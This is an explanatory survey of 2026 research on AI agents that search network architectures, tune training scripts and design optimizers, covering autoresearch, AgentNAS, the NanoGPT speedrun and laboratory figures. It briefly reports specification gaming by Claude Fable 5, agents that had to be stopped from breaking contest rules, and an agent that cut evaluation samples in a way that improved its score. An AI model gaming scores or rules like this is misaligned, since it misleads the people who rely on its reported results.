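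The most direct test of a language model against random choice is *What an Autonomous Agent Discovers About Molecular Transformer Design* (Wijaya, 2026), which reports 3,106 five-minute experiments on networks with about 8.6 million weights. The agent came from autoresearch, a framework in which a language model edits a training script and keeps the changes that help. The random baseline drew the depth, width, number of attention heads, activation function and type of attention from a fixed list. On English text, the agent's search was not significantly better than random choice ($p = 0.63$), although only the agent could also tune the training settings. But with three to five runs per method, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. On SMILES, a text notation for molecules, the agent beat random choice.

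*Agentic Neural Architecture Search* suggests that the language model contributes mainly by creating a good search space. In its system, AgentNAS, a language model designs a network and then divides it into slots, each with several alternative modules. A conventional search picks the combination. Evolution and random search did equally well at this last step, each winning on three of six tasks. On CIFARTile, a task with images made of four CIFAR-10 pictures, random search over 160 combinations reached an error of 11.3%. In an earlier search space built from a human-written grammar, 1,000 random trials had reached an error of 69.1%.

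The language model thus wrote the search space, which people had written for NASNet and DARTS. Its starting design beat the best published network on 10 of 17 small tasks before the conventional search began. After that search, AgentNAS was best on 11. Some of its gains were smaller in repeated runs. On a task with images projected onto a sphere, the conventional search lowered the error from 45.1% to 38.7% in the main experiment, but only from 47.4% to 45.2% on average over ten seeds.

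### Architecture against tuning

An agent that edits a whole training script can improve the training procedure as well as the network. To separate the two effects, Wijaya ran a second agent that could change only training settings such as the learning rate. The gain from tuning is this agent's best improvement over the default network, and the gain from architecture is any further improvement by the unrestricted agent.

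On English text, the default scored 1.153 bits per byte (lower is better), tuning alone scored 1.147, and the unrestricted agent scored 1.123. Architecture changes therefore accounted for 81% of the improvement. On molecules, tuning alone did better than the unrestricted agent, at 0.581 against 0.586. On proteins, neither tuning nor architecture changes had a significant effect. The agent's changes to the network were mostly known ones, such as gated feed-forward layers and sharing one set of keys and values among all attention heads. Part of the gain on text may have come from speed, since a change that makes each step faster allows more steps in a five-minute run.

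In the AgentNAS experiments, searching over designs and training recipes together also beat tuning the recipe alone on five of six tasks. On CIFARTile, the language model's first network had an error of 69.6%. Tuning only its recipe for 160 trials reduced this to 57.2%, while the joint search reduced it to 11.2%. AgentNAS's final networks also beat those from the grammar-based search on four of the six tasks when both used the grammar-based search's recipe. Language models have therefore found architectures that improve on tuning alone on several small tasks, but not on all of them.

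### Larger models and adoption

Small trials are an unreliable guide for language-model searches too. Wijaya trained 20 architectures for both five minutes and two hours, and the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.54. In Safdar and Saadeldin's project, three training choices had the opposite effect once the agent moved from CIFAR-10 to a larger network and a harder dataset. Mixup, for example, which blends pairs of training images, lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 but raised it on the harder dataset. The agent rechecked such choices only after people told it to. On ImageNet, 18 proposals raised accuracy from 77.65% to 77.91% but increased the number of weights by 20%.

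Liu and colleagues report the strongest result so far at a larger model size. Their team of agents started from Gated DeltaNet-2, a human design from 2026 that controls erasing and writing separately, and had up to 80 rounds to work with models of 150 million weights. The best design, Context-First DeltaNet, adds a vector as a second memory, which contributes to the output regardless of the current token's query. With 1.3 billion weights, it beat Gated DeltaNet-2 on language modelling, common-sense reasoning and retrieval.

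This comparison avoids several of ASI-Arch's problems. The search rejected designs whose training steps took at least 1.2 times as long as the baseline's. Designs that needed more computation per token trained on fewer tokens, so every model used the same total computation. Liu and colleagues also tested only their best design at the larger size, so choosing among finalists could not inflate the result. All models used the same optimizer settings, though, rather than settings tuned for each design.

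In published tests, Context-First DeltaNet beats a current human design at equal training compute, but only among linear-attention models with up to 1.3 billion weights. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has more than 1,000 times as many weights. Large models also rarely use linear attention alone, and a better linear layer might help less in a model where some layers use full attention.

No large model is publicly known to use an architecture that a language model designed. As far as their developers have disclosed, people designed the new layers in DeepSeek-V4 and Nemotron 3. Context-First DeltaNet appeared in October 2026, too recently for anyone to have built a large model around it. ASI-Arch's designs have been available for longer, but each of their extra paths needs efficient code before it can run fast on large clusters, and engineers have little reason to write that code for an uncertain gain of half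 a point.

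## Agents that run training experiments, 2026

Wijaya's molecule experiments used autoresearch, a small program that Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI, published in March 2026. Many people have since used coding agents to improve training scripts with little supervision. These agents are language models that write and run code in a loop and act on the results. People discussing this work often conflate three claims: that agents tune existing designs well, that they find designs people would not, and that the leading AI models already contain such designs. The evidence for the first claim is by far the strongest.

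### How autoresearch works

Autoresearch has three main files. People write the instructions in one. Another prepares the data and fixes the way of scoring, and the agent may not change it. The third holds the network, the optimizer and the training loop, and the agent can rewrite any of it. The agent repeats four steps:

1. It edits the training script.
2. It trains the network for exactly five minutes.
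3. It measures bits per byte on held-out text.
4. It keeps the edit if the score improved, and otherwise goes back to the previous version.

This score does not depend on vocabulary size, so the agent can compare very different networks (Garry's List, *karpathy just turned one gpu into a research lab*). The time limit also makes speed part of the score, but Wijaya's two-hour retests showed that a five-minute run is an imperfect guide to a longer one.

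### What the agent changed

Karpathy ran the agent for about two days on a 12-layer version of nanochat, his small open language model. Kahn (2026) reports in *‘The Karpathy Loop’* that the agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements. Karpathy then applied all 20 to a larger model. According to gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026), that model had 24 layers, and the time it needed to match GPT-2 fell 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

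AI Productivity describes the main changes:

- The agent added a missing multiplier to the normalized queries and keys in attention, which had been spreading its attention too widely. If one position scores 2 points higher than another, the softmax gives it 7.4 times the weight. Multiplying the scores by 1.5 raises this to 20 times.
- It regularized the value embeddings, extra learned vectors that feed into attention.
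- It widened the attention window, which limits how far back some layers can look. Karpathy said he had forgotten to tune it.
- It corrected AdamW's settings and the schedule for weight decay.

An earlier run had kept 15 of 83 changes, including new values for batch size, warmup and learning rates. Nearly all these changes adjust parts that people had designed. The test on the larger model is good evidence that the improvements were real, because a lucky score in one of 700 short runs would not make a different model train faster. However, both models were small, and the 11% applies to the 20 changes together.

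### The dispute over AutoML

Critics told Karpathy that he had rediscovered AutoML. He replied that earlier architecture search was "totally useless by comparison", because his agent writes arbitrary code, learns from previous experiments and can use the internet.

Karpathy is right about the search space. NASNet's controller could only choose from 13 operations, while autoresearch can add any operation that someone can program. But the agent made little use of this freedom. Karpathy acknowledged on Hacker News, a technology forum, that without more specific instructions the agent seemed to default to something like hyperparameter tuning, and that he had considered calling the project "autotune". One commenter argued that Bayesian optimization would have found most of the changes much faster, but offered no measurements.

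Someone would still have had to list the settings for Bayesian optimization to tune. A person who had forgotten the attention window might have left it off the list, and a missing multiplier becomes a setting only when someone adds it to the code. Part of the agent's advantage was that it read the whole script and found what was missing. Calling earlier searches "totally useless" is still an exaggeration, since they produced networks that phones use.

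### Tuning designs that people have already optimized

Nanochat was one person's project, so it may have had more room for improvement than a design that many people had worked on. The NanoGPT speedrun is a harder test. In 2025, *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* found that agents struggled even to reproduce improvements people had already made to the speedrun, but by 2026 agents were setting records on it.

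Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two weeks of work by OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code on a version of the contest that fixes the network and the data. Contestants may change only the optimizer, schedules, starting weights and a few other settings to reach a target loss in as few steps as possible. The agents used about 14,000 GPU-hours on about 10,000 runs. They reached the target in 2,930 steps at best, 2% fewer than the human record of 2,990. By the break-even condition, the search would save as much compute as it used only if the same saving applied to about 700,000 GPU-hours of later training. Training a leading model takes more than that, but Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* expresses no strong conviction that methods from this contest would work in real model training.

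The agents also tuned less carefully than a good researcher would. When they tried a new optimizer, they did not always adjust the learning rate first, so they may have rejected good candidates, possibly including SOAP. They kept adding components and rarely tried removing any. A thorough round of removals improved the record by about 20 steps, a third of the final lead over the human record. People intervened about 100 times, mostly to check on progress, but sometimes to stop an agent from breaking the rules or spending too long on one method.

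*First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026), from the company Recursive, reports a larger gain on Karpathy's original task. A public project with dozens of people and hundreds of agents had already lowered the score to 0.9372 bits per byte, and Recursive's system reached 0.9109. Its solution matched Karpathy's first overnight result about 1.3 times faster than the public project's best solution did. The gain was much smaller on the main NanoGPT speedrun, where people had made 83 record-setting contributions. There, the system cut the time by 2.2 seconds, or about 3%.

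Results also depend on the language model. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train a CIFAR-10 classifier to 94% accuracy as quickly as possible. The starting point was a 1.98-second solution from Hiverge, a company that builds agents for this kind of work. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not improve on it, even with up to 100 million tokens per attempt. According to the title, Claude Fable 5 set a record but also engaged in specification gaming, which means exploiting loopholes in the rules.

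### Whether agents find designs people would not

The speedrun's history allows a rough comparison between human ideas and those of agents. METR (2026), an organisation that measures AI capabilities, classified 77 records from May 2024 to March 2026 by how novel and how deep their ideas were. Four of them credit an agent alongside a person:

| Agent system | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Hiverge | Faster distributed training and a change to the gates on skip connections |
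| Locus | A program that merges several steps of the loss calculation |
| Aster | More efficient memory access |
| Station | A higher minimum learning rate, and short sequences early in training |

METR rated all four records as shallow or moderate, and as imported or adapted from existing work, whereas a third of all records after the first 20 rested on ideas that originated in the contest. But the four looked much like other recent records, and METR considers four cases too few to show that agents have shallower ideas than people. Nobody knows how many failed attempts preceded them or how closely people directed the agents. Station also found that the compiled program had been ignoring one of its settings, a bug people had missed for months.

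METR estimates that shallow and moderate changes together made training about 21 times faster, out of a total speedup of 31 times. An agent that never had an original idea could therefore contribute a lot, as long as people kept supplying ideas for it to adapt.

Prime Intellect tested originality more directly by requiring every proposal to pass a novelty check. Neither agent improved on the baseline under this rule. The test had no human control group, and most original ideas from people also fail, but the same agents set records when they were free to combine published methods.

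Agents did change the architecture when people pointed them to suitable sources. Karpathy told his agent to look for ideas in the NanoGPT speedrun, and the time to match GPT-2 fell again, from 1.80 hours to 1.65. The agent did more tuning and also added a gate and a skip connection, both based on the human contestants' work.

Recursive's result is harder to classify. One of its system's largest gains came from a better memory for short stretches of text, which a talk listed by AI Engineer (2026) describes as hashed bigram and trigram embeddings. These look up a learned vector for each recent pair or triple of tokens. METR's list of records includes a similar method for pairs, which METR rates as a deep idea. Recursive also started its system from a plain Transformer with AdamW, and the system reached 0.9344, slightly better than the public project's best score. The company accepts that this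 may not be independent rediscovery, since the language models could already have learned many of the techniques in training.

### Two optimizers from agents

Two 2026 projects asked agents to improve on Muon. In *OPTScientist* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026), the agents write optimizers in a small typed language. Every quantity in the language has a declared kind, such as a matrix or a row, so a compiler can reject an impossible program before training starts. One language-model role proposes a hypothesis, another writes candidate programs, a third compiles and tests them, and a fourth reviews the results. The system uses the candidates to train models of four sizes, from 50 million to 514 million weights. If the searches keep failing, it can add new building blocks to the language.

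In *The Agentic Researcher*, Zimmer, Pelleriti and colleagues (2026) gave a general coding agent the benchmark code from Semenov's team and asked it to improve Muon using the memory that Muon saves compared with AdamW. The agent worked for over 20 hours without human intervention.

| | OPTScientist | The Agentic Researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the test model | 1.1 billion weights | 124 million weights |
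| Length of the run | 3,000 steps, 3.15 billion tokens | 10,000 steps |
| Improvement over Muon | 0.57% fewer bits per byte | About 5% lower perplexity |
| Tuning | No budget given for the baselines | More than 40 experiments and a wider sweep of settings |
| Repeated runs | None reported | Several random seeds |

The two percentages are on different scales. Bits per byte is proportional to the loss, while perplexity grows exponentially with it. For a model with a loss of 2.5 per token, a 0.57% reduction in loss would lower perplexity by about 1.4%.

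The optimizer from OPTScientist, called RS-MR, computes the update for a weight matrix as

$$U_t = s_t \odot a_t \odot \frac{\text{orthogonalize}\big(\text{rownorm}(m_t)\big)}{\alpha_t}$$

Here $m_t$ is the running average of the gradient, as in Muon. RS-MR scales the rows of $m_t$ to equal size, then orthogonalizes the result. The gates $s_t$ and $a_t$, which take values between 0 and 1 for each block of the matrix, shrink the update where the running average or the proposed step agrees poorly with the current gradient. The damping factor $\alpha_t$ is $1 + 0.3\,\sigma(z)$ with $z$ never negative, so before clipping it always lies between 1.15 and 1.3 and acts much like a slightly lower learning rate.

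The gates and damping make RS-MR take smaller steps than Muon at the same learning rate. With gates of 0.7 and 0.8 and a damping factor of 1.15, for example, a block moves about half as far. Part of the gain could therefore come from a better step size, which tuning Muon's learning rate might also have provided. The gap between AdamW and Muon is another reason to doubt the result. AdamW scored 0.898 bits per byte and Muon 0.803, a difference of over 10%, but Wen's team found only a small difference between the two at about this size after careful tuning. The run was also short, with fewer than three training tokens per weight.

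Zimmer and colleagues provide better evidence, though only for a small model. About two points of the five-percentage-point gain came from adding weight decay, which the benchmark's version of Muon lacked. Moonshot had already published that fix. The other three came from normalizing the running average before orthogonalization. The agent tested each change separately and then together, so how much each contributed is clear. It also found a version that kept nearly all of the gain without using extra memory.

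Before Zimmer and colleagues required separate tests, the agent tended to combine several changes in one experiment. In one case it also reduced the number of evaluation samples to save time, which happened to improve its score. The researchers added explicit rules against both.

Both projects arrived at the same main idea, normalizing before orthogonalizing. Prime Intellect's agents used it too, after finding it in the public contributions to the speedrun, where it was called MuonEq. Zimmer's agent identified three recent papers on related forms of normalization, and the team does not claim its method is new. Agents can evidently find useful variants of Muon, but people were finding similar ones at the same time. No independent group seems to have retested either optimizer.

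### The laboratories' own figures

AI companies report much larger effects from their own laboratories. Machine Heart's *Recursive AI Takes Its First Step* relays Anthropic's figures that Claude could make training code about three times faster in May 2025 and about 52 times faster in April 2026. The 52-fold speedup appears to come from Anthropic's internal test of automated research, which Prime Intellect describes as optimizing a model on a CPU node, a server that trains without GPUs. Such a figure depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is. On the NanoGPT speedrun, where people had already removed most of the waste, agents gained 2% or 3%.

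Anthropic's September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development uses a different measure, the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision. That share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic notes that it used its own models to make these ratings. The figure is a share of work, not a gain in speed. If people led as much work as before and everything Claude led was extra, total output would be 1/0.74, or about 1.35 times its earlier level. This is consistent with the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, in which Anthropic found no sustained doubling of progress.

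OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system able to carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the work and set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention. OpenAI's target for a fully automated AI researcher is March 2028.

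Agents did less well in an outside test of research without a fixed score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 two research questions from unpublished conference work. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions ended similarly. Two cases cannot establish a failure rate, and newer models have appeared since. But the results suggest that agents that can lower a fixed score may not do as well on questions where they must also decide what counts as a good answer.

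### Agent-found designs in leading models

As with architectures, no developer has publicly credited an agent with the optimizer of a leading model, but this is weak evidence that agents have contributed no designs. Closed laboratories rarely say which optimizers they use, and a new optimizer can spread quickly. Moonshot had used Muon on a much larger model within four months of Muon's first speedrun record, and an optimizer that an agent found in early 2026 could have spread as fast. Closed laboratories are more likely to have already used training settings tuned by agents, since agents do this work well and Anthropic says Claude leads 26% of its research. But neither Anthropic's figure nor OpenAI's definition of a research intern specifies how much of that work concerns model design.
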